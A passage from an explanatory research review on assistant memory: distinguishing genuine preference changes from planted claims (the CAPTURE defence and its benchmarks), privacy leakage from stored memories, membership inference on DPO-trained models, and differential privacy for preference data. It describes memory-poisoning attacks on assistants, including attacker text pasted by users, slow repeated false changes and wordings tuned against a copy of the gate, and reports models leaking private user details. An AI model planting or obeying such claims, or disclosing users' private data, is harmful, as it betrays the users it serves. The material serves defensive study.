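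A smaller experiment tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions. The models received only the relevant conversations: those expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. They scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. The models were much better at acting on a stated change than at inferring one. Human annotators could usually infer the change, with at least two of three picking the intended new preference in 86.7% of the 60 cases they checked.

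The same problem appears when the preference changes come from real behaviour. In the social-media benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, even the system that best tracked changing preferences used an outdated preference 25.7% of the time.

Users could help by stating their changes plainly. Unfortunately, a plainly stated change is also exactly what an attacker would plant.

### Why a change of mind can look like a planted claim

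*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) addresses both problems together. It gives the example of an assistant that has recorded a user's preference for detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, the assistant reads a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries with no code. The wording could be the same whether the user has moved into management, wants brevity in only one kind of meeting, or was being sarcastic after a long answer, or whether an attacker put the sentence in a document that the assistant retrieved.

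When a new claim contradicts an existing belief about the user, existing systems often consider recency, meaning how long ago the user last confirmed that belief, and provenance, meaning the channel by which the claim arrived, such as the user's own message, a retrieved document or a tool. Both are easy to check, but neither is conclusive. An attacker can often choose when a claim appears, and a user may express a real change in a shared document. A user may also paste somebody else's text into the conversation, which the system then records as coming from the user.

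Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule that uses only these two cues. Let δ be the total variation distance between genuine changes and planted claims, which is the largest difference between the share of genuine changes and the share of planted claims that fall in any given set of times and channels. It is 0 if the cues have the same distribution for both and 1 if they never overlap. The attacker tries to minimise δ.

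Suppose a rule accepts a share *a* of genuine changes and a share *b* of planted claims. Since it sees only the two cues, *a* − *b* cannot exceed δ. Its false acceptances are *b* and its wrongful rejections are 1 − *a*, so

false acceptances + wrongful rejections = 1 − (*a* − *b*) ≥ 1 − δ

If δ = 0.3, the two error rates add up to at least 0.7. For example, a rule that accepts only 10% of planted claims must reject at least 60% of genuine changes. A rule that ignores the cues and rejects everything has a total of 1, so using the cues can lower the total by at most 0.3.

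Hossain and colleagues measured δ for one simulated attacker by matching 480 planted claims with genuine changes on the same topics. They estimated it at 0.335, which puts the minimum total error at 0.665. A provenance filter, which accepts whatever comes through the user's own channel and rejects the rest, accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine changes. Its total error was therefore also 0.665, so no other rule using only the two cues could have done noticeably better on these data. An attacker who imitated real changes more closely would raise the minimum.

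The limit does not apply to a system that uses more information. When a separate classifier read the whole history of each case, its two error rates added up to about 0.33, half as much. The history can show, for example, whether the user has changed this preference before or hinted at the change in other conversations.

Asking the user is another way to avoid the limit. When δ = 0.3 and planted and genuine claims are equally common, the best rule is wrong 35% of the time. Asking is better if the chance of a wrong answer plus the burden of the interruption, measured on the same scale, is less than 35%.

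This assumes that people reliably recognise their own preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* reports an experiment in which 50 people chose between chatbot answers and then explained each choice. In 200 cases, the page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and people failed to notice 91% of the time. Some justified a choice they had never made. These people had no stake in the answers, and the paper cites earlier work in which people missed fewer swaps (67%) when the subject was their own moral attitudes. Users may do better still with a lasting preference about their own work. But some could well confirm a planted claim if the system asked them to, so an open question about what they want is probably safer.

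### How CAPTURE handles a new claim

CAPTURE first uses a small language model to extract any claim about the user's preferences, along with the claim's scope, likely duration and source. About seven in ten messages or documents contain no such claim, and the model learns to skip them.

A second trained model, called the gate, then decides what to do. It keeps a running estimate of the user's state, which it updates with each new event and also adjusts for the time in between, so nine quiet days count differently from nine minutes. It chooses among six actions:

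- keep the existing belief and ignore the claim;
- add a new belief;
- narrow the existing belief to a context, such as detailed explanations in design reviews only;
- revise the belief;
- quarantine the claim;
- ask the user.

The gate gives each action a probability and prompts the user for input when these probabilities are too evenly spread. Hossain and colleagues set the threshold so that this would happen at most once in 12 interactions.

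A quarantined claim stays in storage, but the assistant cannot use it when answering. If further evidence supports the claim within 14 days, CAPTURE moves it into active memory. If not, CAPTURE drops it. In tests, this quarantine process accounted for 58% of the attacks that CAPTURE blocked. But CAPTURE may also drop a genuine change if nothing confirms it in time.

CAPTURE sorts its active beliefs into three layers: stable values, preferences tied to a context, and passing goals. Before any learned adjustment, confidence in an unconfirmed belief halves in about 69 days for stable values, 7 days for preferences and 1.4 days for goals. Overwriting a stable belief takes at least two confident statements through the user's channel in separate sessions, or three in one session, so a single planted sentence is not enough, though a persistent attacker might succeed. Safety limits are kept outside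 this memory, so no entry can relax them.

### Results on synthetic episodes

No existing benchmark contained both real changes of preference and planted claims, so Hossain and colleagues built one. It has 2,400 short episodes about 480 invented users, each with 12 to 20 events. In some episodes the user's preferences stay the same. In others they change suddenly, gradually, back and forth, or only in certain contexts. A third group contains sarcasm, typos and weak hints that should change nothing. A fourth contains planted claims, and in a fifth the user's wishes conflict with a safety rule.

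These results are from 480 episodes about 96 users who were not in the systems' training data. The win rate is how often a language model, given the user's true preferences, chose a system's answers over an unpersonalised model's.

| Method | Planted claims that changed answers | Genuine changes followed | Sarcasm, typos and hints wrongly stored | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent entries | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% | 63.8% |
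| Replace old claims with new ones | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% | 66.1% |
| Provenance filter | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% | 61.5% |
| Transformer trained on the same labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% | 69.3% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% | 71.5% |
| True preferences supplied | 0% | 100% | 0% | 82.4% |

CAPTURE improves on the provenance filter in every column. A fairly ordinary neural network (fourth row), trained on the same labelled examples and able to ask the same kind of questions, achieves most of this improvement without CAPTURE's layers or its continuous model of time. Those parts reduce poisoning by a further 4.4 points.

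Provenance is still worth recording. When Hossain and colleagues removed it from CAPTURE, poisoning rose by 14 points. Removing the gate raised it by 22 points, and removing the option to ask raised it by 5. The filter does better than CAPTURE against claims planted in outside documents, where 4.8% succeed against the filter and 7.0% against CAPTURE. But it does much worse when the user pastes in the attacker's text, because the claim then arrives through a channel the filter accepts. These attacks succeed 43.6% of the time against the filter and 17.5% against CAPTURE.

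They also make up about half of the attacks that still get past CAPTURE. Another 21% repeat a small false change over many turns. Hossain and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem, because these attacks closely resemble a gradual change of taste.

CAPTURE loses its security advantage when an attacker can use a copy of the trained gate to find wordings that the gate is likely to accept. When Hossain and colleagues simulated this attack, CAPTURE's poisoning rate rose from 11.5% to 24.7%. The provenance filter's rate under the same attack was 22.1%, and the difference between the two is within the margin of error. Rewording does little against the filter because it ignores wording. CAPTURE still follows more genuine changes, so a developer might reasonably prefer it, though more for its usefulness than for its security. A provider could also make this attack harder by keeping the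 gate's weights private.

Twelve outside testers who had not seen the benchmark's attacks wrote 240 of their own. These attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the filter. Both rates are higher than for the benchmark's own attacks, which suggests that the benchmark's attacks are somewhat too easy to stop.

All the figures in the table come from synthetic episodes. Language models wrote the text, and the program that generated the episodes also supplied CAPTURE's training labels. The test episodes came from a different family of language models, which reduces the risk that CAPTURE merely learned patterns specific to one model. Three people judged 720 events without seeing the program's labels, and the labels matched their verdicts 83.6% of the time, so in roughly one case in six people would have wanted a different action from the one the benchmark counts as correct.

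### Results on other histories

Hossain and colleagues also ran CAPTURE, without further training, on an earlier version of HorizonBench. It contains no planted claims, so it tests only whether the defence gets in the way of real changes. CAPTURE revised beliefs correctly 78% of the time, about the same as the method that favours recent entries (79%). It was better at resolving contradictions, at 72% compared with 58%. The provenance filter scored only 57% on revising beliefs, which is surprising, since HorizonBench consists of users' own conversations with an assistant and the filter should accept what users say. (These scores use different measures from the 52.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, so they are not comparable with it.)

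In a test with real people, 40 participants talked to an assistant in four to six sessions over two to three weeks. The assistant had no lasting memory, so it could not steer them towards any of the systems being compared. After each session, participants reviewed every preference the software had extracted and labelled it genuine, temporary, limited to a context or wrong. Hossain and colleagues then replayed the histories to each system, planting six claims per person that the participants never saw.

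The planted claims succeeded 12% of the time against CAPTURE (95% interval 7% to 18%) and 15% against the provenance filter (9% to 22%), so there is no real evidence that CAPTURE is more secure on real histories. Both did clearly better than the method that favours recent entries, against which the claims succeeded 43% of the time. CAPTURE's answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 67.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the filter and 63.0% for the method that replaces old claims with new ones. Participants also rated CAPTURE's answers slightly higher than those of the replacement method (4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8).

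The replay favoured CAPTURE because whenever the gate triggered a question, the answer came from the participant's stored label and was therefore always correct. In the synthetic episodes, 8% of the answers were wrong. Nobody in the study answered such a question during a conversation, so the results do not show how often people would confirm a false claim or how many questions they would tolerate.

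## What stored preferences reveal about a person

A user record can harm the person it describes even if every entry in it is true. Anyone who gets into the provider's files or buys the company may be able to read it. An assistant that writes to other people on the user's behalf can reveal parts of the record to them. If the provider adds the user's choices to shared training data, an outsider may find traces of those choices in the trained model.

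### What the provider holds

Outsiders can rarely see what an assistant has stored, but the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their data under this law and donated it. The histories log each time ChatGPT saved a memory, so the team could match 2,050 memories, from 65 of the users, to the messages that triggered them.

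Only 4% of those messages contained a request such as "remember" or "store", and ChatGPT saved the rest without the user asking. This method would count a request in unusual words as automatic, but a second audit makes that an unlikely explanation for the high share. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched for requests in four languages, allowed for misspellings, and still found that over 95% of memories were automatic. Their 1,057 users came from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

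Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the memories by content. It labelled 28% of them as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, most often names and details of the user's economic or social situation. It labelled 7% as containing data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, mostly about health, and 54% of participants had at least one such memory. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT was not supposed to save sensitive details unless the user asked. These figures are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on only 74% of the labels.

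The labels for psychological content were more reliable, with 93% agreement. GPT-4o found wishes, intentions, feelings or beliefs in 52% of the memories. Nearly three quarters of those entries recorded desires, a category that includes the ordinary preferences the feature is meant to store, so the 52% figure is less alarming than it sounds. But some entries were much more personal, noting that a user was lonely or afraid of failure.

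Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are grounded in what users said. That figure measures how many of a memory's words appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories, and it falls to 47% when the memory is compared only with the message that triggered it. A more informative measure is GPT-4o's assessment of meaning, which classed 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

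That guess is harmless, but similar guesses about illness matter more. Zaman and Hoque used a language model to classify 179,057 conversations and found personal health information in 21% of them. They report that ChatGPT's memory tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits.

ChatGPT's memory system has since changed. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list of separate memories is now the "legacy" version. Improved memory continually updates a broader summary, and ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail. The 96% figure has no direct equivalent in the new system because it no longer saves one entry in response to one message. Users can read the summary, but it may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. OpenAI switches improved memory off by default in its healthcare and regulated workspaces and tells those customers not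 to enter patients' health information when using it.

### Details that reach the wrong person

Researchers usually judge disclosure by contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow in ways that fit the setting in which people share it. For example, it is appropriate to include a diagnosis in a letter to a doctor but not in one to a landlord.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people. Each had about 147 attributes in memory and about 45 tasks, such as applying for a loan. GPT-5 labelled each attribute as necessary or inappropriate for each task from the viewpoints of three people with different attitudes to privacy. The team kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Each model then wrote five messages per task, and an attribute counted as leaked if it appeared in any message for a task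 where it was labelled inappropriate.

By this measure, GPT-4o leaked 15% of attributes, GPT-5 25% and Qwen-3 32B 69%. GPT-4o leaked the least partly because it shared less information overall. It shared only 44% of the details a task required, compared with 57% for GPT-5.

Rare leaks add up. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. The figure reached 25% when it wrote each message five times. If each message has a chance p of revealing a given detail, the chance that n messages reveal it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 1,000, the chance over 200 messages is 18%.

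Newer models seldom disclose private information directly, but their messages can still reveal it. In one example from *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The travel coordinator can guess from these requests that the user has diabetes.

Huang and colleagues gave each assistant 27 ordinary memories about a person and three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as a religion, an illness or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message about travel, meals or meetings. A second language model read only the reply and made up to three guesses about the writer. They counted only tasks that did not require the sensitive information, and subtracted how often the second model named the attribute when the assistant did not have the three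 records. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of five replies revealed the attribute.

| Model | Stated outright | Guessed | Stated, after a warning not to overshare | Guessed, after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
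| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The warning barely reduced usefulness. GPT-6.1 Sol met all the real requirements of a task 94.8% of the time with the warning and 95.1% without it. Once the warning was in place, removing the condition's name from the memories did not help, because the records still listed things like insulin. More reasoning also made little difference.

A colleague skimming an email would probably notice less than the guesser, which had instructions to look for private attributes. Some users would also care more about getting a refrigerator than about privacy. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine, and checking with the user before sending anything more revealing.

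The hotel example fits a wider pattern. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve several users, reports that private details are much harder to suppress when they look relevant to the task than when they are clearly unrelated. Unrelated memories still surface, though. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a median failure rate of 53% across 18 models on questions where a memory from another part of the user's life should have played no role. They had searched for cases likely to provoke this failure, so the figure doesn't show how common it is in ordinary use.

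Even a stored preference about style can show up in writing to the wrong reader. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had models write to lenders, lawyers and tax officials on behalf of users whose stored preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences 86% of the time and GPT-5.2 41% of the time. Telling the models to apply only suitable preferences cut these rates to 13% and 22%, respectively.

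Training can reduce or increase leakage. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that cut the share of attributes a small model leaked on CIMemories from about 26% to under 5%. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it disclose more personal information without being asked, for instance by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### What an attacker can recover from a trained model

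Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. For preference data, the attacker needs a candidate preference pair and access to the probabilities that the model assigned to both responses before and after preference training. DPO makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, especially for the pairs it trains on. The attacker therefore computes

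score = ln( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − ln( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

and guesses that pairs with high scores were in the pool. If training tripled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the score is ln 6 ≈ 1.79.

A successful attack reveals only that the pair was in the pool, and the attacker must already have the pair's text. This can still do harm if the attacker knows who wrote the prompt. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that prompts may concern health, legal or financial problems.

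The attacker may also learn which response the person preferred. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score, so if the pair was in the pool, the order with the positive score probably matches the person's choice. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, argue that often only the choice is sensitive, because the text is public or machine-written, while choosing between two answers to a political question can expose someone's beliefs.

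The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a random pair from the pool scores higher than a random pair from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, reached 0.93 against a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. They reached only 0.56 with the same attack on film reviews, and suggest that this task was so easy that the model learned the general rule without needing to memorise pairs.

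The attack scored 0.52 on the Stack Exchange data when the developers used a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, since only the reward model then trains directly on the pairs. However, *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) warns that when a provider uses a reward model to pick the best of N answers, each pick leaks a little information about the reward model's training data, and the leaks add up over many queries.

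More recently, *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) reported an average AUROC of 0.80 against a 2-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Each of the three runs tested at most 100 pairs from the training data and the same number from outside it. Adding artificial pairs that reward the model for withholding private identifiers lowered the AUROC to about 0.6, though not for every kind of pair. This method offers no formal guarantee like that of differential privacy.

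Even with an AUROC of 0.80, most of the pairs an attacker flags can be wrong when few candidates are in the pool. If the scores for pairs inside and outside the pool follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of outside pairs catches about 46% of inside pairs. With 100 of 10,000 candidate pairs in the pool, the attacker would correctly flag about 46 and wrongly flag 990. An attacker who holds many pairs from one user could do better by adding up the pairs' scores, because the errors partly cancel.

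### Whether a user latent reveals politics or health

The VPL, SPL, PReF and LoRe papers measure how well their vectors predict choices. They do not test whether anyone could infer a user's politics or health from the vectors, so that question remains open for these methods.

The closest evidence comes from VISTA, which asks questions from values surveys. Its vectors predicted a person's other answers better than an average profile did, so a vector can contain information about someone's values, at least when the record consists of questions about values.

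Choices about style should reveal less. Five choices between two answers have only 32 possible outcomes, so they supply at most five bits of information about the person. However, VPL's encoder also reads the text of the prompts, so z could retain traces of what the user asked about. A question about insulin might affect z even if the user's choice of answer did not. If z has collapsed, it reveals nothing about the user. LoRe's weights are less exposed to the content of prompts, because the text affects them only through differences between the scores of two responses.

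A thief would also have to work out what the numbers mean, because base rewards have no fixed meaning. The thief could, for example, collect the vectors of users whose politics are known and train a classifier on them. Researchers could run the same test on PRISM, whose participants both described themselves and rated answers.

### Deleting what the system inferred

Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory created from it. OpenAI tells users to delete both, and to remove the information from any archived chats, files and connected apps where it appears. The "Don't mention this again" option only reduces how often ChatGPT refers to something. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

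Users can also stop ChatGPT from using past chats, and OpenAI then schedules what ChatGPT remembered from those chats for deletion within 30 days. The chats remain, so ChatGPT may infer the same things again if the user turns memory back on.

The influence of a deleted item is easier to remove from weights than from text memories. If a user deletes one choice, a system like LoRe can refit the weights to the remaining choices, so the deleted one no longer affects them. A text memory may already have shaped later memories, as Dash and colleagues suspect happens in ChatGPT, and deleting the original would leave those later memories in place.

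Deleting a record also does not undo training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. Dash and colleagues therefore propose catching sensitive details before the user sends them. Their tool would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In their tests, over 94% of the reworded queries no longer tied the sensitive detail to the user.

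### Inferences under European law

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes conclusions about people as well as facts they supplied. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, the note that someone likes Nirvana and a user latent stored under that person's account would both count. Nearly every ChatGPT memory is probably personal data, so the 28% that Dash and colleagues report is better read as the share with plainly identifying details.

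Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process such data. In 2022 the Court held that these rules also cover data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. In that case, the name of someone's partner could disclose their sexual orientation. The rules could plausibly cover a list of insulin supplies too, even if no memory mentions diabetes.

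People can ask for a copy of the inferences made about them and, in many circumstances, have those inferences corrected or erased. These rights work better when preferences are stored as text than as vectors, because a user cannot spot a mistake in a vector.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI stores every exchange with its role-playing chatbots, which some people talk to for months, as TechSpot explains in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and scheduled an auction of its platform, including the chats, for 1 December. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in court. Giella lists them in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

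Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises a press release in which California's attorney general set out the main concerns about the sale. The data came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and some contained what users had told characters posing as therapists and doctors. The sale also included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged, so a buyer would get the company's inferences about people as well as what they wrote.

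The attorneys general argued that Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the only publicly named bidder was formed one day before the company picked it.

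## Differential privacy for preference data

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person's data from the result of a computation, such as a trained model. This limit holds against every attack on the published result, including membership inference and attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does not cover the raw data, so it does not stop a company from selling its users' chats.

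A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

for every set of results O and every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one protected unit. When δ is zero, seeing the result can change the odds of any guess about that unit by at most a factor of e^ε. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a person chose the concise answer or the detailed one. With ε = 0.5 the attacker can become at most 62% sure, with ε = 1 at most 73%, and with ε = 5 more than 99%. At ε = 16 the permitted odds are about 9 million to 1, so the guarantee means very little, although real attacks may achieve far less than it allows.

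The number δ allows a small probability that the limit fails. It should be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

Later processing of a private result cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. If a procedure uses the same data several times, the values of ε for each use add up.

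Differential privacy limits only how much a person's own data can affect what a model reveals. If an outsider learns from the model that people who ask about insulin tend to want short answers, they can still apply that to someone whose data were never used.

### What counts as one unit

Label-level privacy hides which response a person chose and treats the texts as public. This suits paid annotators who compare machine-written summaries of public Reddit posts, but not real users, whose prompts can contain personal information. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* gives the example of a prompt in which a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area describes having early-onset Parkinson's disease. Hiding which answer that person preferred would leave those details unprotected. Record-level privacy covers the prompt, both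 responses and the label, but only for one preference pair at a time. User-level privacy covers everything one user contributed, which is presumably what most people would expect from a promise of privacy.

The same ε gives annotators much weaker privacy when the protected unit is small. Annotators in the Community Alignment data set made a median of 67 choices, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per choice amounts to ε = 67 for the typical annotator.

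*Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) protects an even smaller unit, the position of one response in one ranked list. Its method takes a user's ranking of eight responses and releases only a noisy split into four good and four bad. It rarely misplaces the best and worst responses, and most of its errors fall near the middle, where they do least harm. If a user ranks ten lists at ε = 1 each, the total ε is 10 when only one response moves in each list. If the rankings may differ in any way, the total is at most 70, because seven moves can turn any order of eight responses into any other.

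### Randomised response

Statisticians devised randomised response in the 1960s to get honest answers to embarrassing survey questions. Each person reports the truth with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. At ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, people report truthfully three times in four. A user's device can randomise the answer before sending it, so even the provider receives only the randomised version.

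In the two-type example, users pick the style they want 80% of the time. After flipping, a user who wants concise answers reports a concise choice with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, and a user who wants detail reports one with probability 0.35. Each reported choice therefore multiplies the odds of the matching type by 0.65 / 0.35 ≈ 1.86 instead of 4.

Random flipping also halves the rate at which the preferred style builds its lead over the other, from an average of 0.6 per choice to 0.3. Each step of that lead adds ln 1.86 ≈ 0.62 to the log-odds instead of 1.39. Together, these effects mean the system needs about 4.5 times as many choices. With five true choices, it favours the wrong type for about 6% of users. With five choices subject to random flipping, this rises to 24%, and the system needs about 23 such choices to bring the figure back to 7%. VPL's test with 25% of labels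 flipped showed that learning under this much noise is possible, though its simulated users were perfectly consistent.

Those extra choices also weaken the user's privacy, since ten choices at ε = ln 3 give a total ε of about 11. This total is exact for randomised response, because a given set of ten reports can be 3^10, or 59,049, times as likely under one record as under the opposite one.

To keep the total for ten choices at 1.1, the system would have to flip each choice with a probability of 47%. Each report would then multiply the odds by only 1.07, so even ten reports that agreed would leave the odds below 2 to 1.

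### PrivDPO

Jiang and colleagues protect the labels in the shared training pool with PrivDPO, which puts the randomness inside DPO. For each pair, DPO changes the model's parameters in a direction that depends only on the texts, by an amount proportional to a number ψ between 0 and 1. This number is high when the model still favours the rejected response. Reversing the label replaces ψ with ψ − 1 and leaves the direction unchanged, so it is enough to randomise ψ. PrivDPO replaces it with

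- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise

At ε = ln 3 and ψ = 0.5, this gives +1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4, so the average is 0.5, the same as in ordinary DPO. Plain randomised response gives +0.5 and −0.5 with the same probabilities, so its average is 0.25.

PrivDPO is equivalent to the existing technique of randomised response with a loss correction. If a developer flips labels at a known rate q and applies the standard correction for that rate to the DPO loss, the correction adds q / (1 − 2q) to ψ when the label is unflipped. With q = 1 / (1 + e^ε), this equals PrivDPO's 1/(e^ε − 1), and the flipped case matches too. PrivDPO's lead over the uncorrected baseline therefore measures the benefit of the correction. Because of the equivalence, users' devices could flip the labels once and the provider could correct the loss afterwards,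 without ever holding the true labels. The provider could then train on the flipped labels repeatedly without weakening privacy further, whereas each new pass of PrivDPO over the true labels adds another ε to the privacy loss.

On new pairs from HH-RLHF, Jiang and colleagues measured how often training raised the probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary DPO scored 64.8%. At ε = 1, PrivDPO scored 63.6% and plain randomised response 60.3%. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO lost 5.1 to 5.6 points on each of the three small models tested. GPT-4.1 chose PrivDPO's answers over ordinary DPO's 40% to 49% of the time at that setting.

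They also trained models of up to 32 billion parameters at ε = 0.5. The largest scored 65.2% with PrivDPO and 55.5% with plain randomised response. This shows that PrivDPO works at that size, but they report no score for ordinary DPO there, so the results don't show how much privacy protection lowers the score.

For comparison, they tried DP-SGD, the standard way to train a neural network privately. It computes a parameter change for each record, caps its length at a fixed maximum, and adds random noise to the total. DP-SGD protects the whole record, which is a stronger guarantee for the same ε. Even at ε = 16, it scored only 55%, and training took six times as long as with ordinary DPO.

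### Protecting the whole pair

DP-SGD does badly here partly because it must add noise to billions of parameters. Two methods from 2026 apply the private step only to a much smaller model.

In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) present DPPrefSyn, a method that uses the real preference pairs only to learn a few simple reward models, which then label artificial data.

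1. It turns each real pair into a vector, the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and compresses this to 20 numbers.
2. It sorts the vectors into five clusters and fits a linear reward to each cluster with DP-SGD. The compression and the clustering also use up part of ε.
3. A language model writes five answers to each of many public prompts. DPPrefSyn picks a cluster at random, in proportion to its size, and makes a new preference pair from the answers that its reward scores highest and lowest.

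On HH-RLHF at ε = 2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on DPPrefSyn's artificial pairs beat the test set's preferred responses 56.48% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Gao and Yang compare this with 37.02% for the same model trained on the real pairs with DP-SGD, also at ε = 2. Little of this 19-point gap reflects a better privacy method, because the gap was almost as large without privacy. DPPrefSyn without noise scored 57.53%, and non-private training on the real pairs scored 38.72%. Adding privacy therefore lowered the win rate by between one and two points in both cases.

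Most of the gap comes from the language model that wrote the artificial answers. Before any preference training, imitating the preferred answers gave 55.21% with the artificial data and 31.53% with the real data. Gao and Yang report that DPPrefSyn keeps an advantage when both methods use the same generator, but the choice of generator matters a great deal. On another data set at ε = 4, a Qwen model trained on artificial pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 51.69%, below the 54.92% from private training on real pairs. When a newer Qwen model wrote the answers, the win rate was 86.52%.

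They also set δ to exactly one divided by the number of records, which is large enough to allow a procedure that publishes one record at random.

DPPrefSyn's clusters capture some differences in taste, but its artificial pairs are not linked to real users. A developer could not use them to train PReF or LoRe, which require records of which choices came from the same person.

The decoupled method trains only a reward model privately, then uses it to pick the best of N answers from an unchanged language model. The reward model is a single linear layer on top of a frozen network, so each preference pair can change it only by a limited amount, and DP-SGD rarely has to clip gradients. Picking answers does not use the preference data again, so the picks can leak no more about a pair than ε allows, however many answers the provider serves. This bounds the gradual leakage from best-of-N selection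 described earlier.

With n pairs and d parameters, the theory bounds the loss of reward by terms proportional to

d / n + d / (n²ε²)

The second term is due to privacy, and it shrinks faster than the first as the number of preference pairs grows. With 32,000 pairs and ε = 0.5, it is 8,000 times smaller than the first, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The experiment on HH-RLHF fits this. The reward model predicted 58.9% of choices at ε = 0.5, 59.4% at ε = 1 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Accuracy hardly depends on ε, so the frozen network is probably what limits it, although there is no result without privacy for comparison. Private versions of DPO and RLHF scored only 52% to 53%. This comparison is harder to interpret because those models were scored by the total probability they gave each response, which tends to be lower for longer responses, whatever the model has learned about preferences.

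### Survey answers

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, compared label-level and record-level methods on the World Values Survey. They trained models to predict a group's median answer to each question. Without privacy protection, a 9-billion-parameter model had an average error of 0.0917 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest error was 0.0891 with randomised response, at ε = 16, and 0.1453 with DP-SGD, at ε ≈ 513.

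These results favour label-level methods, but they don't show that privacy can be achieved without losing performance. On a question with four possible answers, randomised response at ε = 16 changes a label about three times in ten million. The chance that it altered even one of the 1,500 training labels was roughly 1 in 2,000, so the run had effectively no privacy protection. A limit of e^513 on the odds is too loose to be meaningful, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that large values of ε offer little practical protection.

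The unit of privacy is also odd, because the label belongs to a group. Each question appears in 20 rewordings with the same label, so if the method randomises each copy separately, the total ε for one question is up to 20 times the stated value. Qi and colleagues leave protecting a respondent's full set of answers to future work.

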